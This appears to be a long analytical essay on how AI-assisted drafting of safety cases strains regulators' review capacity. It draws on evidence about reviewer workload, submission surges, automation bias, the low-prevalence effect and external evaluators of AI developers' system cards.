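Newer models have weakened part of this case. Graydon and Lehman's description of language models as systems that reproduce patterns without regard for truth is a poor guide to what current models can do. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the Idaho trial is some evidence of this, though the trial compared them on only one subsection. The worry about memorised examples also applies less to this trial, because the template was new and no finished documents in that format were public. Still, the models were describing a plant, so their scores are limited evidence of how well they would argue for its safety.

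The Department of Energy's figures suggest that typing takes more time than Graydon and Lehman allowed, at least for some documents. If a team really spends four to six weeks turning one agency's safety analysis into another agency's chapter, it spends much of that time finding, rearranging and rewording existing material. Automating that work can save substantial money even if it contributes nothing to the original analysis.

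Their concern about people is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on how capable the model is. Somebody at the company has to understand the reactor well enough to answer for it, and writing has been one way to gain that understanding. In the talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025), a veteran of the field, distinguished struggle that helps people produce a good assurance case from struggle that gets in the way. Automating the unhelpful kind is pure gain, but automating the helpful kind could leave a company with a better document and engineers who know less about their own system.

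Habli, Alexander and Hawkins have a similar hypothesis, that safety cases work partly by educating the people who write them. A fair test would give similar teams the same system, let only some use a model for drafting, and then ask every team about hazards that none of the documents mention. The trials in Idaho and at the Department of Energy examined the documents and did not test the engineers.

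### What still costs as much as before

A language model can now write readable text, put it into a regulator's format and add references to hundreds of documents at very little cost, though the references are not always right. In Idaho, GPT-4o cited its sources inconsistently, while Claude gave a document and section number for each technical detail. Updating a safety case is also cheaper, so an operator has less excuse for one that describes the equipment as it was twenty years ago.

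Physical evidence has not become easier to produce in the same way. For the warehouse robot, a model could write a claim about wet floors, a test plan and a blank results table in seconds, but somebody would still have to wet the floor and run the trials. By the same 95 per cent calculation as before, the company would need about 3,000 successful trials instead of 200 to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent, however good the language model was.

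The Idaho chapter, for example, lacked several basic nuclear quantities, including the shutdown margin, which measures how securely the control system can keep the reactor shut down. The engineers had not yet finalised those values, so the tool had nothing to retrieve. Operating experience takes even longer to acquire. A company can learn how a valve ages only by running it for years or finding someone who has.

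Hazard analysis and engineering calculations have probably become moderately cheaper. AI models can suggest possible hazards and write simulation code, which saves skilled people time. A regulator still shouldn't rely on a simulation until someone has compared its results with measurements.

### AI developers' own documents

Companies that build AI models are in a different position because much of their evidence comes from software. A developer can put thousands of test questions to a model without building anything physical, so both the tests and the text can become cheaper. The developer reports the results in a system card, which describes a model's abilities, risks and safety tests at release, or in a separate risk report.

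Some of these documents have grown quickly. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was a little over 40 pages, and its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 three months later was 120. Two documents do not establish a trend, and the second covered two models and reported many more tests. Readers cannot tell from page counts alone whether the extra pages are evidence or padding, or how much of the writing a model did.

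Disclosure statements do not necessarily show how much of a document a model wrote. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a statement that "any use of generative AI" followed ethical guidelines and that the authors vetted the work for accuracy. A reader cannot tell from this whether a model wrote half of the text or none of it.

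## What happens when documents grow faster than the capacity to review them?

In a hypothetical case, a company needs 25 working days to write a safety document and a regulator needs 25 to review it. If a language model cuts the writing to one day, the process shrinks from 50 days to 26, and review accounts for 96 per cent of it. Almost all further time savings would have to come from shortening the review.

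The number of documents can also grow. In a year of 250 working days, one writer used to produce ten documents, and one reviewer could read them all. With AI, the writer could now produce 250. Even if the company settles for 40, the reviewer has time for only a quarter of them.

### Load and capacity

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this limit as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of documents that arrive in a period, L is the time it takes to review one properly, and C is the reviewing time available. The inequality follows because reviewing all V documents properly takes V × L, and the reviewers have only C. In the example, ten documents at 25 days each take 250 days, and forty would take 1,000.

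The regulator then has a few unattractive options. It can let 30 documents wait, which keeps the reviews thorough but holds up the applicants. It can give every document about six days instead of 25. Or it can review ten properly and approve the rest unread.

Suppose it does the last of these, and that 30 per cent of documents contain a serious error, which a proper review catches 80 per cent of the time. When ten documents arrived each year, an average of three had errors, of which the reviewer caught 2.4 and missed 0.6. Now 40 arrive and 12 have errors. If the reviewer checks ten documents at random, he or she still catches 2.4 errors on average but misses 9.6. A manager who tracks the number of errors found will see no change. Naito makes the more general point that an institution can respond only to the errors it detects.

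Giving each document less time has drawbacks too, and the best evidence comes from American patents. Patent examiners get fewer hours for each application as they rise through the pay grades. The legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied what happened after these promotions. According to Naito's summary of their 2017 paper, examiners searched less and granted more patents despite having more experience, and the patents they granted were less valid on average. A promotion can also bring lighter supervision, so lack of time may not explain the whole change.

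Patent examiners who are short of time probably approve more applications, because to reject one they have to find a reason and write it down. Safety regulators are partly protected from this pressure because the applicant has to make the case. But a reviewer who wants to challenge a long document still has to read enough of it to frame a question.

### How much time extra reviewers buy

Naito's main result concerns growth. Suppose an agency has exactly enough reviewers today, its load grows by 30 per cent a year, and it doubles its staff. The load will be 1.3 times today's after one year, 1.69 times after two and about 2.2 times after three, so it overtakes the doubled staff during the third year. The exact time is the solution of

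1.3^t = 2, which gives t = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

A second doubling buys another 2.6 years and requires twice as many new recruits as the first.

If the agency also keeps hiring, the equation becomes (1 + g)^t = s(1 + at), where g is the annual growth of the load, s is the starting capacity divided by the starting load, and a is the fraction of the starting capacity that the agency adds each year. Naito proves that the load always overtakes capacity eventually if g is above zero, because the load compounds while capacity grows in a straight line.

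The following times come from applying Naito's formulas to the same agency, starting just after it has doubled its staff:

| What happens next | Years until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| The agency hires nobody else | 2.6 |
| It doubles its staff again immediately | 5.3 |
| Each year it adds 10 per cent of its starting staff | 3.9 |
| Its staff grows by 10 per cent a year, compounding | 4.1 |
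| Its staff grows by 20 per cent a year, compounding | 8.7 |
| Its staff grows by 30 per cent a year, compounding | Never |
| It hires nobody else, but the load grows by 15 per cent a year instead of 30 | 5.0 |

Naito's assumption that capacity grows in a straight line makes little difference at ordinary rates of hiring. Capacity that grows ten per cent a year keeps up with the load for 3.9 years without compounding and 4.1 with it. The outcome depends on whether the number of reviewers can grow about as fast as the load. To match 30 per cent growth for five years, an agency would need nearly four times as many reviewers as it started with, and somebody would have to train the new ones.

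The assumption that the load keeps compounding is more doubtful. If language models triple the number of documents and the number then levels off, an agency can solve the problem permanently by tripling its staff. Naito chose 30 per cent as an illustration and calls the inequality "an uncalibrated hypothesis". There is also no direct evidence on whether the hours needed per document are growing. Naito expects them to grow, partly because a reader who doesn't know where a statement came from has to work out whether it reports a measurement or a guess.

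Review capacity could also shrink. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people become expert checkers by doing routine work when they are young, so a firm that automates its junior jobs trains fewer future reviewers. They call this the "missing junior loop". The loss would take years to show up in a regulator's staffing figures. AI reviewers could increase capacity if their judgements were trustworthy enough, and they could multiply as easily as AI writers.

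### Surges where anyone can submit

The best data on growing loads come from outside safety regulation, in fields where anybody with a computer can send something in.

arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, the most in its history. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, analysed the monthly counts without trying to detect AI-written text. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8 per cent a year from 2022 until late 2025, so the arrival of ChatGPT made no visible difference to the number of papers. In the first nine months of 2026 they were nearly 28 per cent higher than a year earlier. The growth rate changed at about the turn of the year, shortly after companies released models that could carry out long tasks with little supervision.

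Mathematics grew the most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Contaldi calculates that two-thirds of that growth came from an increase in the number of authors, from 8,267 to 13,536, and only 18 per cent from each author writing more. arXiv's new limit of two submissions a month per person therefore does not address most of the increase.

Contaldi counted papers but did not assess their quality. Some of the extra mathematics is surely good, but a correct proof can take as long to check as a wrong one. arXiv only screens papers, so the increase will reach journal referees later, if the authors submit the same work to journals. Contaldi used a language model to collect the data, analyse it and write the first draft, and had a complete draft in 3.75 hours. Contaldi estimates that the same analysis would otherwise have taken at least a working week.

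A widely quoted earlier estimate is less reliable. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, estimated that scientists who adopted language models raised their output by 24 to 89 per cent, depending on their field and background. They dated adoption from the first month in which a detector flagged one of the scientist's abstracts. But posting five papers in a month is more likely to trigger a flag than posting one, even if the detector flags abstracts at random. The months before the first flag therefore tend to be quieter than average, so output seems to rise afterwards.

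In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) tested this by replacing the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find". The apparent rise in output was just as large. They claim only that this method cannot measure language models' effect on productivity, not that there is no effect. Contaldi's counts avoid the problem because they depend on calendar dates rather than a detector.

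Peer reviewers have turned to AI as well. Contaldi cites an estimate, reported by *Nature*, that 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) reports that a separate examination of 300 papers submitted to the conference found at least 50 with invented references, which three to five expert reviewers per paper had missed. Checking that a reference exists takes no expertise, but it is slow, dull work, which is presumably the first thing a busy reviewer drops.

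The largest one-month jump was in Japan. The Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) lists 82,188 patent applications for December 2025, up from 30,507 in November. The December figure was 169 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to a Japan Patent Office overview. Jones Day's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026) calls the increase an "unusual surge" that lifted the year's total well above any in the previous decade.

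The link to AI is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Naito cites a Japanese trade publication that connected the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but a few very large filers could also explain a one-month surge. Most of these applications may not have reached an examiner yet. In Japan, an applicant has three years to request examination, which costs 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim. Anyone who filed thousands of speculative applications would have to pay that fee for each one before an examiner reviewed it.

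Volunteers who maintain free software have no such fee to protect them. curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. According to figures for 2025 that Cao repeats from curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, AI wrote about 20 per cent of the reports, and the share of all reports that described a real flaw fell to roughly 5 per cent, so volunteers had to read about 20 reports to find one that did.

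However, AI cannot fully explain curl's trouble. Out of 100 reports, 20 came from AI and five were valid, so at least 75 were invalid reports that the maintainer did not attribute to AI. Better models may also produce more correct reports. That would be good for curl's users but might not save the volunteers time, because somebody has to fix each real flaw. Naito calls this the "response" part of the load and argues that more accurate AI does not reduce it.

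### Effort used to say something about quality

Readers who cannot check everything look for clues to quality, such as how much effort the writer made. Economists call this a costly signal. It works only if the effort is harder or less worthwhile for people whose work is bad. Once a machine can make the effort for everyone, readers lose this clue just as they have more to read.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured this with job applications. It used records from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a short letter and an asking price. The sample covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored the letters on nine questions, such as whether the writer had understood the task, and the researchers gave most weight to signs that the letter was written for that particular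 job. A letter got no credit for tailoring if the worker had sent an almost identical one elsewhere. The website's click records also showed how long each worker took to apply after opening the advertisement.

Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on these letters helped a worker as much as cutting the asking price by $25.67, for jobs that mostly paid between $30 and $250. By the spring and summer of 2024, that figure had fallen to $14.85, and the average number of applications per job had risen from 29 to 63.

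The employers had good reason to change their minds. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters, and workers who wrote better-tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average time was only about a minute and a half, so a useful signal took little effort. In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that wrote the letter automatically. The tool's letters scored more than twice as high on average as letters from before ChatGPT, but those that workers had spent longer on scored lower than the rest. A good letter no longer predicted a good rating, while time spent on the application still did, but employers could not see it.

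Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information at all. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. In 2024, however, employers still gave real letters some weight.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same tool on the same website but measured tailoring more simply, by the overlap in keywords between letter and advertisement. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52 per cent. Employers started to rely more on each worker's record on the website, and the correlation between that record and getting a reply rose by 22 per cent. Newcomers may have lost some work as a result, but the study found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages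 in the five months after the launch.

Something similar may have happened to scientific writing. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose was associated with a higher chance of reaching a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among papers their detector flagged as AI-assisted. Their data end in June 2024, and sentence complexity is a crude measure, but an editor would now be mistaken to take elaborate prose as a sign of careful research.

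Even before language models, a long and expensive document was a poor sign of careful work, as the Nimrod safety case showed. Signs of carelessness were more useful to reviewers, who could look more closely where they found a blank section, a number that changed between chapters or a hazard still marked "Open". A language model can remove all of these signs without anyone having done the missing analysis. A developer can instruct the model to leave gaps visible, as the Department of Energy's trial did, but the reviewer has to trust that the developer gave that instruction.

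Reviewers might fall back on reputation, as the employers did, but that would be risky in safety work. BAE Systems and Boeing had decades of experience when they produced the documents that failed on the Nimrod and the 737 MAX. A freelancer's record covers many small jobs with quick results, whereas a company may run a reactor or an aircraft for years before anyone learns that the safety argument was wrong.

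### Why unchecked work gets used anyway

Catalini and colleagues argue that when reviewers are scarce, many companies will use AI work unchecked rather than wait for review. In their model, the cost of getting AI to do a task keeps falling, while the cost of checking the result stays tied to human time. The range of tasks a company can afford to automate therefore grows faster than the range it can afford to verify. Competition then makes it "privately rational" to use unverified work, because the company collects the gains and other people bear much of the risk.

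In an invented example, a company would earn an extra £1 million by launching a product now instead of after a month-long safety check. There is a 1 per cent chance that the product has a fault that the check would find. The fault would do £200 million of harm, of which the company would have to pay £50 million.

- The expected cost to the company of skipping the check is 1 per cent of £50 million, or £500,000. That is less than the £1 million it gains, so it skips the check.
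- The expected cost to everyone is 1 per cent of £200 million, or £2 million. That is more than £1 million, so the company should have checked.

If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would wait. Cao similarly argues that checking is worthwhile for a reviewer only when the chance of telling good work from bad, multiplied by what is at stake, exceeds the cost of checking. Penalties raise the stakes. Courts have fined lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, and Cao argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because failing to check costs them more.

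Catalini and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and they did not measure how often companies skip checks. It also applies more to some industries than others. A company cannot legally run a commercial reactor without a licence, so a shortage of nuclear reviewers should cause delays and pressure on the regulator to approve faster. UK aviation allows more unchecked work, because providers can go ahead with any change that the Civil Aviation Authority does not select for review. If providers proposed twice as many changes and the authority reviewed the same number, the number of unreviewed changes would more than double without anyone breaking a rule.

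The argument applies best to AI developers, since they usually decide for themselves when to release a model. If a developer waits for a thorough review, a competitor may launch first.

### Would safety regulators face the same surge?

Very few companies can apply for a reactor licence. A language model might well help a student post a paper on arXiv, but it will not help the student design a reactor, raise the money and find a site. Naito limits the argument to fields open to any submitter, and reactor licensing is not one of them. The surges in preprints and patent applications are therefore weak evidence of how many companies will approach a nuclear regulator.

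Even without new applicants, the hours of review needed can grow faster than reviewers can supply them if existing applicants write longer documents or revise them more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five companies each submit one safety case a year, and each takes 2,000 hours to review. The regulator needs 10,000 hours a year. If the documents become 50% longer, so that each takes 3,000 hours, and the companies issue a new version every three months, then fully reviewing every version takes 5 × 4 × 3,000 = 60,000 hours a year, six times as many.

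Most of that increase disappears if reviewers can focus on what has changed. If each later version takes a fifth as long as a full review, the total is 5 × (3,000 + 3 × 600) = 24,000 hours, which is 2.4 times the original load. But a language model asked for a new version may reword passages whose meaning has not changed, so that a comparison of the two texts marks nearly everything as new. Small changes can also have wide effects. If the manufacturer updates the warehouse robot's braking software, the description of the robot might change by one line, but the 200 braking trials would no longer be evidence about the robot in use.

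Part of the extra load would be worth having, because a safety case that keeps up with ageing equipment also tells reviewers more.

The need for physical evidence should slow the growth. Contaldi found that submissions rose most in subjects where people can do all the work at a desk. In theoretical particle physics, growth rose from 4 per cent in 2025 to 22 per cent in 2026, while in experimental particle physics, where papers depend on large machines and teams, it fell from 14 per cent to 11. Another of Contaldi's measures, based on long-term trends, shows a less clear difference between the two fields. A complete safety case is closer to an experimental paper, but answers to a regulator's questions, summaries, reformatted analyses and revisions are desk work, and the trials in Idaho and elsewhere have concentrated on these tasks.

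### Outside reviewers at AI companies

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few developers, but they release new models far more often than anyone designs a new reactor, and each release can bring another long system card. There are few outside reviewers.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask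 for delays.

Six people can do at most six person-years of work in a year. The NRC's review of NuScale's first reactor design took about 125, by NuScale's count. The comparison is rough, because the METR staff are not deciding on a licence and Anthropic's own employees also do safety work, but it gives an idea of how little outside attention is available for products that change every few months. Both arrangements involve METR, so they also draw on some of the same people. Unless METR hires, a second company's agreement with it adds less capacity than an agreement with an organisation that was not already doing this work.

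The embedded reviewers' access to the company may matter more than their reading speed. They can ask an engineer what went wrong last week or look at a test that was left out of the system card, so they may find hazards that the document omits. But the longer the system card is, the less time they have for this kind of investigation.

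## Why do reviewers approve what they have not checked?

Rubber-stamping means approving a document without checking the claims the approval covers. Lack of time only partly explains it. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod reports without reading them, even though the project lasted nearly four years. The FAA's specialists looked at Boeing's documents but still had trouble understanding what MCAS could do.

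A reviewer may have no time to check, may look and miss the error, or may gain nothing by objecting. The signature looks the same in every case, but the remedies differ. For example, more staff will help when reviewers lack time, but will help much less when a reviewer reads the right page and misses the error.

### Not looking

Patent examiners search less and grant more when they have fewer hours per application, but people also skip reading when they aren't rushed. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they checked it at least some of the time.

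People's claims about how much they check are poor evidence of how much they read. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges compared pairs of documents and decided which one a person had written. They saw the first 150 words of each and could open the rest. In 76.3 per cent of responses, they decided from the preview alone. These judges had little at stake, and a nuclear inspector who read only the first page would be taking a much bigger risk.

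### Errors that hardly ever occur

A reviewer who does read everything may still miss an error because errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in 2005 by having volunteers search pictures for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

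Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether experts doing their real jobs miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They added them slowly enough that only about 1 per cent of all the cases the radiologists saw contained cancer. Nine months after that, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing that it was a study. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the session.

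The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. For instance, calling a mammogram suspicious in the session did not send a real patient for more tests. Evans and colleagues acknowledged this problem but could not avoid it, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

The usual explanation is that people become more reluctant to raise an alarm, not worse at spotting problems. Suppose, for example, that a reviewer scores each document by how suspicious it seems and objects to any that scores above a threshold. Sound documents average 0 and faulty ones average 2, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

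| Threshold | Faulty documents missed | Sound documents wrongly challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 3.3 | 90% | Less than 0.1% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling the documents apart in all three rows. Only the threshold has moved. If p is the share of documents that are faulty, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

1 + ½ ln[(1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)].

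When half the documents are faulty and a missed fault is as harmful as a false alarm, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 1. When only one in a hundred is faulty, the best threshold rises to 3.3. A reviewer who uses that threshold will be right as often as possible but will miss 90 per cent of the faulty documents. That would be a bad policy for reactors, where missing a serious fault does far more harm than a false alarm. If a missed fault is 99 times as harmful, the best threshold returns to 1.

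The pooled evidence supports this account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished, so the true effect is probably smaller. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

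Inattention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a search task with rare or common targets and measured how often their minds wandered. Their title states their conclusion, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

The rarity of a kind of error also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. By analogy, a reviewer who finds broken cross-references every week may be good at spotting them but poor at spotting a flaw that turns up once in a career.

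Better language models should make errors in safety documents rarer, and reviewers may then miss a larger share of those that remain. The total number of missed errors can still fall. If 50 documents in 100 contain a serious error and reviewers miss 12 per cent of them, six errors survive. If one document in 100 contains a serious error and reviewers miss it 30 per cent of the time, an average of 0.3 errors survive. There would have to be 20 times as many documents for six errors to survive again. But each review adds less protection, so a company cannot assume that its reviewers will catch the rare bad draft from a tool that is usually right.

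### Experts with bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss its errors, because a machine produced it. The best experiments on it come from medicine, because researchers can give doctors wrong advice about a case with a known answer.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of a new AI product. They made the first ten ratings correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but they still rated only 45.5 per cent correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with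 82.3 per cent when it was right.

Language models have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent did so. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The gap was presumably about twice as large on the three cases with errors.

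Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to reviewing a safety document, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built an assistant that answered dermatology questions and cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions unaided, then saw the assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Overall, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

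In 48 cases, however, the doctor had started with the right answer and the assistant was wrong. When the doctor thought none of the sources supported the assistant, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the assistant, the doctor kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to reject for other reasons.

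Trusting the citations was reasonable, because the assistant was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of the doctors rating a question thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8 per cent of the time when they did not. But a reviewer can also become more confident in a mistake after checking a source that seems to support it. The draft that gives a reactor's safety limit as the top of its operating range would have this effect, because the number is in the cited document.

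Explanations do not reliably protect people from biased AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which such recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when pictures explained them.

Part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general readiness to go along with a confident answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study in which Gaube and colleagues gave participants advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. A consultant's report could therefore mislead reviewers as easily as an AI-written one.

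### Groups that resisted

Other medical studies found much less harm, although their headline numbers need careful interpretation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate was higher among those where it was wrong. Time pressure did not change how often the experts gave in to wrong advice, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

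The same problem affects *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports that pathologists were misled by a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2 per cent. The AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so pathologists were misled in 10 per cent of the cases where they could have been. That is still far better than the radiologists did in the Dratsch experiment, and the two results suggest that the setting matters a great deal.

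*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which some specialists received an AI's assessment of a patient before the consultation. A statistical classifier could not distinguish their clinical notes from those of specialists who had received none. This is evidence against the specialists having copied the AI's assessments wholesale, but the comparison did not examine what they did when the AI was wrong.

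Automation bias also grows as verification becomes more complex, according to earlier research cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. The dermatologists had a few sources on screen, but a reviewer of an air traffic control system may have to open hundreds of documents.

### Longer answers

Longer text can raise readers' confidence without adding information. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which members of the public saw a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions and judged how likely each was to be correct. In one experiment with 179 people, some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement of how sure the model was.

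Participants trusted answers with long explanations most, those with short explanations less, and bare statements least. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone guessing would rate a correct answer above an incorrect one 50 per cent of the time. Participants did so 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with bare statements, which is not a meaningful difference.

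The participants were not experts, and those answering trivia questions were told not to look anything up. An engineer who knows the subject can get far more out of an explanation. The result is most relevant when reviewers have to judge topics outside their own field, as must often happen in a safety case that covers software, metallurgy and human behaviour.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that participants were much less confident in explanations that began with "I am not sure". When the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A safety document with an accurate account of its weaknesses should therefore help its reviewer.

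Readable prose can raise confidence without changing decisions. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited scientific abstracts were more confident when the starting text came from an AI, mostly because they found it easier to read. When the editors did not know whether a person or an AI had written the original, reviewers were about equally likely to accept the edited abstract in either case.

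### What happens with computer code

Software teams have dealt with large volumes of AI-written material for longer than safety regulators have. Before a change goes into a shared program, a colleague usually reads it, and the standard advice is to keep each change small and read it slowly. This is sensible but hard to test, because large changes also contain more errors to find, and reviewers may have good reason to read easy changes quickly. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 1.02 million proposed changes in 207 open-source projects and found that a change's characteristics still help explain the quality of its review, even where AI assists the reviewers. This finding does not establish a safe reading speed for code, let alone for a reactor's safety analysis.

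Reviewers do give AI-written code some scrutiny. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on code written by people. The reviewers may have been more careful with AI-written code, or it may have needed more correction.

Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that AI agents often wrote new code for a job that existing code in the project could already do. Reviewers nevertheless commented more neutrally or positively on the AI's contributions than on people's, which suggests that they missed the duplication. Duplicated code works at first but causes trouble later, when somebody fixes one copy and forgets the other. A reviewer who asks only whether the change works therefore has no reason to object.

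*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested whether reviewers at one company were letting more faulty AI-written code through. It measured how often the people who submitted the code went on to submit repairs. They submitted a repair within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes than after other changes. But they also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, which suggests that they were just busier. After allowing for this, the study found no clear excess of repairs. The method was coarse, since it could not confirm that a repair concerned the same code. It also covered only two weeks, and a fault can take much longer to cause harm. The Nimrod's refuelling equipment and hot duct, for example, were together for about 17 years before the fire.

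### Reading an analysis instead of doing it

Writing an analysis requires decisions that don't appear in the finished text. The engineer planning braking trials for the warehouse robot must choose a floor to run them on, which is an obvious time to ask what the other floors are like. A walk to the loading dock would show that the floor there gets wet. The reviewer reads that the robot stopped in all 200 trials, and nothing in that sentence prompts them to ask about wet floors.

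An engineer writing a safety document who cannot find the shutdown margin has to stop and ask someone. An AI can write a fluent paragraph about shutdown systems without the margin, and a reviewer may not notice that it is missing. Human authors can hide a gap too, but they usually have to know about it first. When an AI writes the draft, nobody at the company may have noticed the gap.

Code reviewers have the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes someone looking at a short list of changes from an AI agent after the tests have passed. The record may not show whether the tests checked the behaviour that mattered, or which of the agent's decisions were riskiest.

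No published experiment appears to have tested this on safety arguments, though Graydon and Lehman called for such experiments in 2025. The medical trials are only a rough substitute because they mostly test whether a person accepts a wrong answer, not whether writing the analysis would have revealed the mistake. A direct test would give two groups of engineers the same amount of time, one to write a safety case and the other to review a finished draft, and compare the flaws each group finds.

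The dermatology experiment suggests an easy precaution. The doctors wrote down their own answer before they saw the assistant's, so they could compare the two. A reviewer could likewise list the hazards of a warehouse robot before opening its safety case. This approach is also untested, and the doctors still abandoned many correct answers.

### Nothing to gain by objecting

Suppose an inspector has a vague doubt about a valve. Writing it up properly will take three days, the applicant will dispute it, and the project will fall behind schedule. If the doubt is unfounded, everyone will know who caused the delay. If the inspector says nothing and the valve is faulty, it may not fail for 15 years, and by then the inspector may have retired.

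In the threshold formula above, the inspector's behaviour depends on how bad each kind of error is for the inspector. A missed fault may do the public 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. But if the two are equally unpleasant for the inspector, and one document in a hundred is faulty, the threshold rises to 3.3 and nearly all the faults get through, even if the inspector is hard-working and honest.

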